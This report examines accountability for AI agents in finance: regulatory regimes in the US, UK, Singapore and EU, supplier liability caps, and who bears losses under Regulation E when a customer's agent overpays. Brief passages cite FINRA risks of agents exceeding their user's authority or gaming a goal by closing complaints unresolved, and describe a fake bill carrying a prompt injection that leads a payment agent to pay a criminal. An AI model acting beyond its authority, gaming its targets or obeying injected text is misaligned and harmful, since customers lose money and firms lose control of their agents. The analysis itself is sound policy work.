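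The survey gives a useful overview, but its counts are not precise. Ren and colleagues do not describe how they searched for studies or chose which to include, except that they left out controls that act while an agent is running, such as pre-trade limits and kill switches. They read some studies only as abstracts or summaries, and one person assigned all the codes, which they call provisional. Banks may also have audit tools that they haven't published. Audit is so neglected in the survey that a better search would probably not change that finding, but it could change the exact ranking.

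Even the two audit studies offer limited evidence. The survey reports more than 4,700 runs on three tasks for *Replayable Financial Agents*, but the paper's current version has 2,957 runs on two tasks and leaves out a portfolio task whose totals were inconsistent. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* by Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) ties each order to a recorded authorisation. According to Ren and colleagues, it blocked all 36 unauthorised actions in its tests and allowed all eight valid ones. It records who permitted an order, but not the reasoning that led to the order.

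Ren and colleagues propose an AI auditor that can read the records but not change them, runs on a different family of models from the trading agent, and cites a record for every finding. A person would approve its conclusions. They have not built it, but they suggest a good test, which is to plant a known fault in an agent's history and count how many affected decisions the auditor finds and how many unaffected ones it wrongly flags. A bank could test its human investigators the same way, starting with a planted customer summary that leaves out a foreign owner.

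## Who inside a financial firm answers for what an agent does?

A financial firm answers to its customers and regulators for what its agents do, even if nobody at the firm approved the action. Which person inside the firm has to answer is less clear. UK regulators can fine a named senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps, and US brokers must designate a supervisor for each type of business. But US bank regulators left agents out of their main guidance on models in April 2026. Suppliers' contracts usually limit how much they would pay, so the firm bears most of a large loss.

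### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI concerns an airline. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the chatbot also linked to a page of the website that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

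In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why a customer should check one page against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but a bank that made the same argument would probably also lose.

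Moffatt had relied on a single false statement that anyone could compare with the airline's policy, so the tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked or who had built it.

Suppose instead that an agent wrongly restricts the furniture importer's account, and the importer misses its payroll. The importer has not relied on a false statement, so its claim would depend mainly on its contract with the bank. No employee decided to restrict the account, and the mistake may have started with any of several suppliers or in the bank's own rules. The importer can claim against the bank without finding out where the mistake started or who was responsible, but the bank has to trace the mistake if it wants money back from a supplier, and has to identify who was in charge if a regulator asks.

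### Brokers in the United States

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers, has no separate rule for agents. In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) explains that its rules are meant to be technologically neutral and so apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool.

The most important FINRA rule here is Rule 3110, which requires a broker to have a supervisory system that suits its business. The broker must also designate a registered principal, a supervisor who has passed the relevant exams, for each type of business. If a broker's AI agent sends clients misleading messages, FINRA can ask which principal supervised that business and what the written procedures required.

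FINRA's report lists several risks of agents. An agent may act without a person's approval or go beyond the authority its user meant to give it. It may take so many steps that nobody can trace how it reached a result. It may also misuse sensitive data, lack specialist knowledge, or pursue a badly designed goal at investors' expense. An agent rewarded for closing customer complaints quickly, for example, might close some without resolving them.

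FINRA's report suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve a person, how to track the agent's actions and how to restrict them, but it creates no new duties. FINRA defines agents as working "without predefined rules or logic programming". Read strictly, that definition would exclude fixed scripts that include a language model, which many firms sell or buy as agents. Rule 3110 covers those scripts anyway, so a broker gains little by arguing that a script falls outside the definition.

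SEC Rule 17a-3 also specifies which records a broker has to make, such as the details of each order, and Rule 17a-4 specifies how long to keep them. A broker clearly has to record an order that an agent places, but may not have to record an exchange between two agents about whether to place it. A broker that kept only what the rules clearly require might therefore comply with them and still be unable to explain a trade. FINRA suggests keeping logs of prompts and outputs and noting which model version the firm used and when.

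When FINRA wrote this annual report, brokers were using generative AI mostly to summarise documents and extract information from them. FINRA may have more to draw on for the next edition, due this winter.

### Banks in the United States

For 15 years, US banks based their model risk management (the process of testing, approving and monitoring the models they rely on) on guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance is expected to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

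The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes good practice for statistical models. Under this practice, a bank tests a model before using it, compares its estimates with what later happens, keeps an inventory of its models, and names the individuals responsible for each stage of a model's life. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

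This leaves some workflows only partly covered. If a bank's agent collects an applicant's details, sends them to a conventional scoring model and acts on the score, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. If the agent entered the wrong income, the model could work correctly and still produce a score that doesn't reflect the applicant's finances. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 2021 statement on models that support anti-money-laundering work, so a US bank reviewing the importer has less specific guidance than before.

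A bank's general duties still apply when it uses agents. The footnote leaves the bank to determine suitable controls for anything outside the guidance through its own risk management and governance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that excluded tools must still meet the expectations that apply to banks in general. Laws on lending, money laundering and consumer protection apply to what the bank does, whatever software it uses. Regulators can also act against unsafe or unsound practices, though they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, even for models the guidance covers.

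In April, the OCC wrote that the agencies would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The consulting firm CRA still described this request as planned in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), published on 9 July, and the agencies do not seem to have issued it since.

### A gap or a deliberate pause?

Two opinion articles in American Banker interpret the exclusion differently. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* presents it as a gap. It argues that although SR 11-7 fitted language models badly, regulators should not have removed that framework without replacing it. Under the old guidance, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. When several agents share a process, the combined result may have no owner. The article asks whether a bank could name the person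 accountable for every agent in its critical processes without first calling someone to find out.

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026) treats the exclusion as a deliberate pause. Testing a model before launch works when people can predict how it will behave, but suppliers continually update language models, and employees use them for tasks the developers never expected. A fixed rule would soon be out of date. It could also stop a bank from using AI to defend itself against attackers who use the same tools without waiting for permission.

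The promised request for information suggests that the agencies intended a pause, but for a bank that already runs agents, the effect is closer to a gap in guidance. The case for waiting is much stronger for some parts of the old framework than for others. Nobody may know yet how to validate an agent properly, but a bank can list its agents and name an owner for each one, however fast the technology changes.

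In November, the OCC filled part of the gap for the banks it supervises. Its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework that examiners can use to assess AI in everyday banking. "Super intelligence" is now the OCC's term for AI, following an executive order.

The OCC (2026) suggests rating each use by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it. These matter more than technical sophistication, so a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

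Under the OCC's framework, a bank's board and senior managers may identify accountable executives and an owner for each use, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The bank may also record what an agent is designed to do, who can start it and when a person must review its work. The framework is for examiners and sets no expectations for banks, so a bank that names nobody has not broken a rule, though it will have difficulty answering an examiner who asks for the owner's name.

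State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Some politicians want much more than this. State attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the agencies to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

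### Named managers in the United Kingdom

The UK's Senior Managers regime makes it easier to identify the responsible person. It has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, regulators can take action against that manager personally, but they must prove that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

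The regime has no dedicated role for AI. At the importer's bank, responsibility for the review agent might fall to the head of operations, who runs the technology, or to the head of the business unit that uses it. It might also fall to the money laundering reporting officer, who oversees the bank's defences against financial crime. If each manager's statement of responsibilities covers only part of the process, each can say that another was responsible. The bank can prevent this by making one of them responsible for the whole agent in writing.

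Senior managers must also delegate only to "an appropriate person" and oversee that person's work. An agent is not a person, so a manager probably can't satisfy this rule by arguing that the agent was competent. The manager would have to identify the employee in charge of the agent and show that they had the skills and time to supervise it.

The most useful precedent involves a supplier's failure at the British bank TSB, which moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018 and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for relying on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without making sure that TSB tested those assurances properly. The case should concern the 81 per cent of firms in the regulators'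 2026 survey that rely mainly on suppliers' assurances about the safety of their AI.

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, also requires a firm to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and monitor the outcomes they get. For example, an agent might refuse fee refunds more often to customers who describe their problem badly. The firm is supposed to look for such patterns and correct them, even if each refusal looks reasonable by itself. The duty covers consumers and some very small businesses, so the importer may be too large to benefit.

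In a June 2026 review for the FCA, Sheldon Mills, an executive director there, considered how well these rules will work for agents. CIO Dive reports that Mills expects AI to become more central to firms' operations, customers to deal with firms through agents, competition to shift and fraud to increase. Mills also expects the main risks to move from harm inside one firm to harm across the system. Firms will therefore need to manage their dependence on model developers closely, and the FCA plans to strengthen its oversight of the whole system and use agents in its own supervision.

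The Senior Managers regime is poorly suited to that kind of harm. If 20 banks use the same model and an update makes all of them freeze the wrong accounts on the same morning, the responsible manager at each bank may still have taken reasonable steps. In that case the regime would have worked as designed, but nobody would answer for the combined damage. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to clarify by the end of the year how much assurance about AI it expects from senior managers.

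### Can a manager defend actions that nobody reviewed?

Under the reasonable steps test, a regulator would ask how the manager chose the system, limited it, tested it and reacted when something went wrong. The test has never required managers to check every action. A head of payments, for example, already answers for millions of automated transfers that nobody looks at.

A manager could therefore pass the test for an agent, but would need evidence about its errors. In the earlier example, a bank's triggers and reviewers missed about nine serious errors a day among 2,000 files, or about 2,250 wrong files over 250 working days. If analysts working without the agent used to miss 15 a day, the manager can argue that the agent reduced the harm. If they used to miss three, the manager approved a change that tripled the number of missed errors. If the bank never measured how many errors its analysts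 missed, the manager can't show whether the agent made things better or worse. A bank has to collect this evidence before it deploys the agent, because afterwards there may be no analysts still working without it.

The defence is also weaker if the firm has overlooked a warning, as Knight Capital did. A manager whose dashboard had shown rising error rates for a month would struggle to argue that the next error was unforeseeable. Better monitoring therefore creates a personal risk for a manager who doesn't act on what it shows, although a manager who avoided monitoring for that reason would be in a worse position.

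For some duties, the firm itself has no such defence. Since June 2022, the UK's sanctions authority has been able to fine a firm that did not know or suspect it was breaching sanctions. If the importer's new owner is on the sanctions list, the bank could be fined for letting money through even though the responsible manager had taken every reasonable step.

### Singapore and the European Union

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that explicitly cover agents. They would make a firm's board and senior management responsible for overseeing these risks. The firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The same model would get a higher rating when it releases payments than when it drafts letters. MAS proposed giving firms 12 months to adapt once it issues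 the final version. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS considers them when it assesses how risky a firm is.

The EU's AI Act is law, but covers fewer financial uses. It classes two as high-risk: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. A firm that uses such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The Act also requires that they remain aware of automation bias, so an insurer can't comply just by having an employee approve outputs without reviewing them.

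These duties apply from December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving technical information to companies that build on their models. If a bank adapts a general-purpose model to score loan applicants, the Act treats the bank as the provider of a high-risk system, so the bank may have a developer's duties as well as a user's.

The importer's review falls outside both high-risk categories, because the importer is a company and the review isn't about credit or insurance. Many of the agents described so far would fall outside them too, including those that repair payments and reconcile accounts.

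EU data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect individuals. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this restriction to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that an agency itself makes such a decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. The ruling matters for suppliers of agents because it means a company can answer for a decision that its customer formally made.

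| Regime | Who has to answer | Status for agents in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | The broker and its designated principal | In force, with no separate rule for agents |
| SR 26-2 | The bank, which should name people for each model | In force, but excludes agents |
| OCC examiner framework | Executives and owners whom the bank may name | In use by examiners, and not binding on banks |
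| UK Senior Managers regime | The manager responsible for the area | In force, with no separate rule for agents |
| MAS guidelines | The board and senior management | Proposed in November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The provider and the firm that uses the system | Duties start in December 2027 |

### What the firm can recover from suppliers

Regulators generally let a firm buy technology from others but not transfer its responsibility to them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, keeps financial firms fully responsible when they use outside technology suppliers. US agencies proposed guidance in September 2026 that would keep banks liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The agencies have extended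 the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

The firm, the software supplier and the model developer each control part of what an agent does, but each is legally responsible for its part only if the contracts provide for that. The first American Banker article reports that suppliers' contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees.

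Suppose a developer's faulty update makes an agent send £1.8 million to the wrong accounts, and the bank can't get the money back. The bank pays the software supplier £240,000 a year, and the supplier pays the developer £60,000. Both contracts have the 12-month cap. The table applies if the bank proves its case against the supplier and the supplier proves its case against the developer.

| Company | What it controlled | What it pays |
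|---|---|---|
| Bank | The agent's task, access and payment limits | £1,560,000 |
| Software supplier | The agent's design and tools | £180,000 |
| Model developer | The model and the faulty update | £60,000 |

The developer caused the error but pays about 3 per cent of the loss. The bank pays about 87 per cent, and would pay all of it if it could not prove where the error started. That is difficult to prove without the developer's own records, so the bank has good reason to demand access to them in the contract. Standard terms also tend to include a warning that a model's output may be wrong, so the supplier could argue that it delivered what it promised. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small one usually has to accept the terms on offer.

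This division makes some sense because the bank chose the payment limits, and a developer that earns £60,000 from a customer can't insure every transaction its model is involved in. But it gives the developer little financial reason to prevent errors that only its engineers could prevent. The incentive to prevent them has to come mostly from concern for its reputation and the threat of losing customers.

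Product liability law is unlikely to help a bank. The EU has extended its rules on defective products to software put on the market after 9 December 2026. The rules compensate individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, but do not cover a bank's purely financial loss.

Insurance leaves gaps too. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from commercial general liability policies, according to the same article. The change is probably less serious for a bank than the article suggests, because these policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property. Professional liability, cyber and crime policies are more relevant to a wrong payment. A crime policy typically requires theft or fraud, so it might pay if a criminal tricked the agent but not if the agent misread an invoice. In the UK, the FCA forbids firms from insuring against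 its fines. Before relying on a policy, a bank should ask its insurer whether it covers specific events, such as a duplicate payment run or a wrongly frozen account.

### What supervisors have asked, and whom they have punished

By June 2026, US examiners had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

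The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious disruption. The central banks' questions seem to have been mostly about cyberattacks and financial stability, because the security company CrowdStrike had just reported that someone, probably in China, had used AI agents to hack South Korean banks. Anand and colleagues rely on unnamed sources and do not say what counted as a satisfactory answer. Still, a bank can hardly show that it controls an autonomous system without knowing who has the authority to switch it off.

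No regulator appears to have publicly punished a financial firm for something a language-model agent did. The closest case involves an older kind of AI. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general that it had failed to test its lending model for unfair results. The attorney general relied on existing consumer protection and fair lending law.

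The penalties against Knight Capital and Abarca also rested on ordinary duties to control and supervise. A first case about an agent would probably rest on similar duties. The regulator would need to show that the firm had let the agent act without adequate limits or checks, but would not have to establish why the model made its mistake.

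## Who bears the loss when a customer's own agent moves money?

Under US law, customers who give an AI agent access to a personal bank account will usually bear the loss if the agent sends too much money. The bank usually bears it if a thief steals the login and makes the payment, or if the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting the agent's instructions. In autumn 2026, several large US banks changed their terms to put more of these losses on customers. Federal law prevents such terms from removing consumers' existing rights, but it gives businesses much less protection.

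### What the bank can see

A customer might connect a general-purpose agent to their bank account and ask it to pay the bills. The bank receives a correct password or card number and an instruction to pay, but not the customer's conversation with the agent, which is usually stored on the AI company's computers. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

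When a bank's own agent makes a mistake, the bank can open the execution trace, but with a customer's agent it has to rely on the customer or the AI company to find out what happened. If a customer complains that the agent was only supposed to pay $200, the bank can't easily tell whether the complaint is honest or the customer has changed their mind.

An agent with the customer's password may be able to access their savings account and add new payees, even if its only task is to pay one bill.

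### When is a transfer unauthorised?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover most electronic payments from personal accounts, including debit card payments. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it.

Regulation E doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account. This exception ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. In the official commentary's example, the consumer is fully liable for transfers by a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

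A consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer depends on how quickly they report it. They lose at most $50 if they report a lost or stolen access device within two business days of discovering that it is missing, and up to $500 if they take longer. They can lose more if they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it. Carelessness does not raise these limits, even if the consumer wrote their PIN on their card. In court, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised.

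Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A court could treat the agent as a tool, like a web browser, and find that the customer made the transfer. It could instead find that the AI company made the transfer using access the customer had given it. The customer would probably bear the loss from an ordinary mistake under either reading.

### One bill, three versions

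Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a $200 electricity bill from a personal account, and the agent sends $2,000.

In the first version, the agent misreads the bill and sends the money to the real electricity company. The customer gave the agent access and the agent exceeded its instructions, so the bank probably doesn't have to refund the extra $1,800. But the electricity company has no right to keep an overpayment, so the customer should eventually get it back or receive credit towards later bills. The lasting damage may be an overdraft fee or a late rent payment. The customer could try to claim for that damage from the AI company, but the company's terms probably limit what it has to pay.

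In the second version, a criminal sends a fake bill, perhaps containing a prompt injection, and the agent pays $2,000 into the criminal's account. US law gives little protection to people who are tricked into sending money themselves, because they authorised the payment. A bank would argue that the same applies to a customer whose agent was tricked. The customer could reply that the criminal made the transfer, using the agent to do it. The commentary on Regulation E supports customers when a criminal obtains an access device, such as a login, by fraud, but this criminal never had the login.

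US courts do not appear to have settled this question. The bank has the better argument if the agent mistook a false bill for a real one. The customer's argument is stronger if hidden text made the agent do something unrelated to its task, such as emptying a savings account. It is stronger still if a criminal hacked the AI company, copied the customer's login and made the payment directly, because the customer never gave the criminal access.

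In the third version, the customer withdraws the agent's permission on Monday, but the agent makes the payment on Wednesday. Who bears the loss depends mainly on whom the customer told. If they only pressed "disconnect" in the agent's app, the exception still applies and they probably bear the loss. If they also told the bank on Monday, the transfer is unauthorised and the bank should refund it. The bank might refuse to refund the $200 that paid a genuine bill, since the customer benefited from it. Changing the password on Monday would probably have prevented the payment.

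When a customer reports an unauthorised transfer in time, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally returns the money.

The rules differ for credit cards. Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use by someone with "apparent authority" doesn't count as unauthorised. Cardholders can also dispute a charge if the seller didn't deliver what it had agreed to, but this doesn't help if the seller delivered exactly what the agent mistakenly ordered. During a dispute, a credit card customer can usually withhold the disputed amount, whereas a debit card payment has already left the account.

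Businesses have less protection. If the furniture importer's own bookkeeping agent sent the $2,000, Regulation E would not apply. For most bank transfers between businesses, state law lets the bank and its customer agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the business may have to bear the loss even if it did not authorise the payment.

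### What the banks changed in autumn 2026

PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that in October, four of the biggest US banks were turning away customers' agents that tried to log in. Agents could still see account information but could not move money on their own.

*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes how the policies differed. Citi did not let outside agents log in or make transactions, but customers could still share read-only information through certain open banking providers, which connect apps to bank accounts. Bank of America said it would limit agents' access to deposits while it developed procedures for deciding who is liable. JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents from client accounts.

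In November, banks also changed who is liable when an agent gets into an account anyway. 송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that Citi's new online terms treat everything an agent does with access the customer gave it as the customer's own action, even if someone has hacked the agent. Inteligencia (2026) notes in *AI Agent Liability* that PNC and Citizens also made customers liable for their agents' actions.

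Citi forbids agents from logging in but also sets terms for what they do once logged in, probably because it expects some to get past its controls. An agent that uses the customer's password in an ordinary web browser can look very much like the customer.

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. The bank writes in its customer summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". It also reserves the right to block such tools.

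According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the agreement itself is stricter. Under its new Section 15, an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". Wells Fargo doesn't monitor what agents do, even when someone has manipulated the information they act on. Customers must supervise their agents, revoke access in time, and keep evidence that they revoked it to show the bank on request. Until they notify the bank, they remain responsible for the agent's actions.

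These terms define an agent so broadly that they could cover a scheduled bookkeeping script with no language model. They also allow Wells Fargo to require customers to register their agents.

Much of this resembles how banks already treated people whom customers let into their accounts. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) made customers responsible for their delegates' transactions, including ones the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this. That responsibility ended once the customer told the bank and gave it a reasonable opportunity to act. An older Citibank agreement for a Macy's store card also made cardholders pay for transactions by people they had let use the account.

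Human delegates at Wells Fargo have their own usernames and passwords, and customers can let some of them view an account but not make payments. An agent that uses the customer's login has no such limits. If Wells Fargo registered each agent and gave it its own login and spending limit, registration would reduce losses as well as determine who bears them.

### Can a contract take away a customer's rights?

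Consumers cannot waive their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act by agreement, though a bank can offer more protection than the Act requires. If Regulation E treats a transfer from a personal account as unauthorised, a contract term that calls it authorised doesn't change that. According to Faisal, Wells Fargo's liability terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation", so they are not written to override these rights.

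| What happened | Who probably bears the loss under Regulation E | What the new terms can change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the bill | The customer, until the electricity company returns the overpayment | Very little |
| A fake bill deceived the agent | Probably the customer, though courts have not settled this | They strengthen the bank's argument, but cannot decide the question |
| A thief stole the login from the AI company | The bank, apart from a small amount | Nothing, if the customer reports it in time |
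| The customer had disconnected the agent but not told the bank | The customer | Very little |
| The customer had told the bank | The bank | Nothing, even if the customer kept no other evidence |

For personal accounts, Citi's reported term on hacking is therefore the most doubtful. If the thief used the login directly, the customer should keep the federal protection, even though the terms appear to assign them the loss. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, says customers are on their own if an agent is hacked or makes a mistake. That is roughly right for mistakes but too pessimistic for many thefts.

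Wells Fargo's demand for evidence also seems to conflict with Regulation E if the bank refuses a refund because the customer lacks that evidence. Regulation E requires the customer to notify the bank, not to prove that the AI company also removed the agent's access. A customer who phones the bank should still write down the time and ask for written confirmation, in case the bank later disputes that the call took place.

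Terms that a court would not enforce can still cost customers money. A customer who reads that they use an agent "AT YOUR OWN RISK" may never ask for a refund. Wells Fargo's May agreement also requires arbitration for most disputes and bars class actions. Few customers will hire a lawyer over $1,800, although the Act lets those who win recover reasonable legal fees. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* quotes lawyers who expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

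### The banks' reasons and the objections

Banks can reasonably argue that they can't price a risk they can't observe. If a bank had to refund every payment that a customer blamed on an agent's mistake, some customers would lie. The bank also doesn't control which agent the customer chooses or how carefully its developer tested it. According to Albu, Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and is working with agent providers to prevent cases where customers can't trace money that an agent has moved.

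The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. They have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. If an agent moves $20,000 from an account that pays 0.1 per cent to one that pays 4 per cent, the customer gains $780 a year and the first bank loses a cheap source of funding. The safety concerns may still be valid, but a regulator should ask whether a restriction protects the customer's money or the bank's profits.

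Consumer advocates objected to the law on deceptive payments long before banks wrote terms for agents. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, has argued that Regulation E should protect people whom criminals trick into sending money. Agents strengthen this objection because the customer may not have seen the false message and can't inspect the model that acted on it. Experts in *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* (Barrett and Olinger, 2026) call for safeguards, limits and oversight when agents move money, but banks' new terms for agents leave most of that work to the customer.

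The AI provider could also bear the loss. At the November panel, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. The provider is usually the only party that can make the agent more accurate, and it can spread the cost over many customers. If one payment in 10,000 caused a loss of $1,800, covering it would cost the provider an average of 18 cents per payment, while a customer without cover would lose the whole $1,800. The provider would still need a defence against customers who gave a bad instruction and blamed the software.

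By December 2026, regulators were examining banks' terms on AI agent losses. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) describes their concern that lenders may be trying to hold customers liable unfairly. California, one of the states involved, is examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

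An examination doesn't mean that the terms are unlawful. The strongest case would probably be against terms that mislead consumers about their federal rights. A term that made customers pay for an agent's ordinary mistakes would be harder to challenge, because Regulation E already leads to much the same result. Federal law limits how far a state can inspect national banks, although a state attorney general can sue them for breaking many consumer laws.

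States may matter more than usual because the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has become less active. In a July letter, House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) wrote that the Trump administration had dropped the bureau's lawsuit over fraud on the payment service Zelle and stopped the bureau's supervision of large banks. They are the administration's political opponents, but the end of the lawsuit is a matter of record.

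### The UK and the European Union

Under UK and EU law, who bears the loss depends on whether the customer consented to the payment. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a correct password doesn't necessarily prove consent. Customers may have to bear up to £35 in the UK or €50 in the EU after a loss or theft, but they can lose the whole amount if they were grossly negligent with their login.

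A customer whose agent misread the $200 bill could therefore argue that they never consented to a payment of $2,000. This argument is stronger than it would be under Regulation E, which deals expressly with people who exceed their authority. But it may fail if the customer gave their password to an unlicensed app against the bank's terms.

Customers can avoid sharing a password by using a licensed payment initiation service, which sends instructions to the bank on their behalf. If the service makes an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the service if the service was at fault. Customers therefore get their money back without having to work out whose software failed, and the service has a financial reason to prevent mistakes.

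Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to reimburse many consumers who are tricked by criminals into making bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The rules are written for cases in which a criminal deceives the consumer, so it is unclear whether they apply when a criminal deceives the consumer's software.

### Signed payment mandates

A payment mandate is a digital record of what the customer allowed an agent to buy or pay. Google announced the best-known mandate system, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

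The customer's phone holds a secret cryptographic key. When the customer approves a mandate, perhaps with a fingerprint, the phone uses the key to sign it. Other companies can check the signature with a matching public key. If anyone changes the amount from $200 to $2,000 afterward, the check fails.

In Google's original design, a customer who was present signed a cart mandate that fixed the items, seller and price. If the agent was going to act later, the customer signed an intent mandate with conditions, such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The card network and the bank received a payment mandate showing that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. This gave the bank some of the information that a login alone would not provide.

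The card networks have developed their own systems. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only for a particular agent within the customer's permissions. Visa Intelligent Commerce also uses tokens and can compare a payment with the customer's instructions. Under Visa's narrower Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its messages to a shop so that the shop can distinguish an approved agent from a malicious program. The signature helps to prove which agent placed an order, but it does not prove that the customer wanted it.

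To see how much a signed mandate could settle, suppose the customer signed one to pay the electricity company up to $200 by Friday.

| Version | What the mandate proves | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the bill | The agent exceeded the limit by $1,800 | Who has to pay for the mistake |
| A fake bill deceived the agent | The payee and the amount were both wrong | Whether the criminal or the agent made the transfer in law |
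| The customer had withdrawn permission | The customer once gave permission | Whether and when they withdrew it, and whether the bank knew |

The mandate establishes almost all the facts in the first version. But under Regulation E, proof that the agent exceeded its instructions may confirm that the customer is liable to the bank for the excess. The same proof would help the customer claim against the AI company, if the company's terms allow such a claim. The mandate is more useful if the bank or card network checks it before paying, because a payment of $2,000 would then fail. A bank that received the $200 limit and paid $2,000 anyway would find it much harder to argue that it could not have known the payment was over the limit.

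Whether a mandate stops the fake bill from being paid depends on how specific it is. A mandate with a fixed payee and a $200 limit would stop the payment. A mandate to "pay my electricity bill, whatever it costs" might not, because a convincing fake bill could satisfy it. Customers will want some flexible mandates, since an agent that has to ask about every bill saves little time. They may also approve mandates without reading them, and if a customer signs for $2,000 by mistake, the signed mandate is good evidence against them.

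The mandate helps least when the customer has withdrawn permission, because a valid signature from last week doesn't show that the customer withdrew it on Monday. The system would also need a time-stamped record of withdrawn permissions that the bank checks before each payment. A short expiry date also helps, because if the mandate had expired on Monday night, the bank could have refused Wednesday's payment without knowing that the customer had changed their mind.
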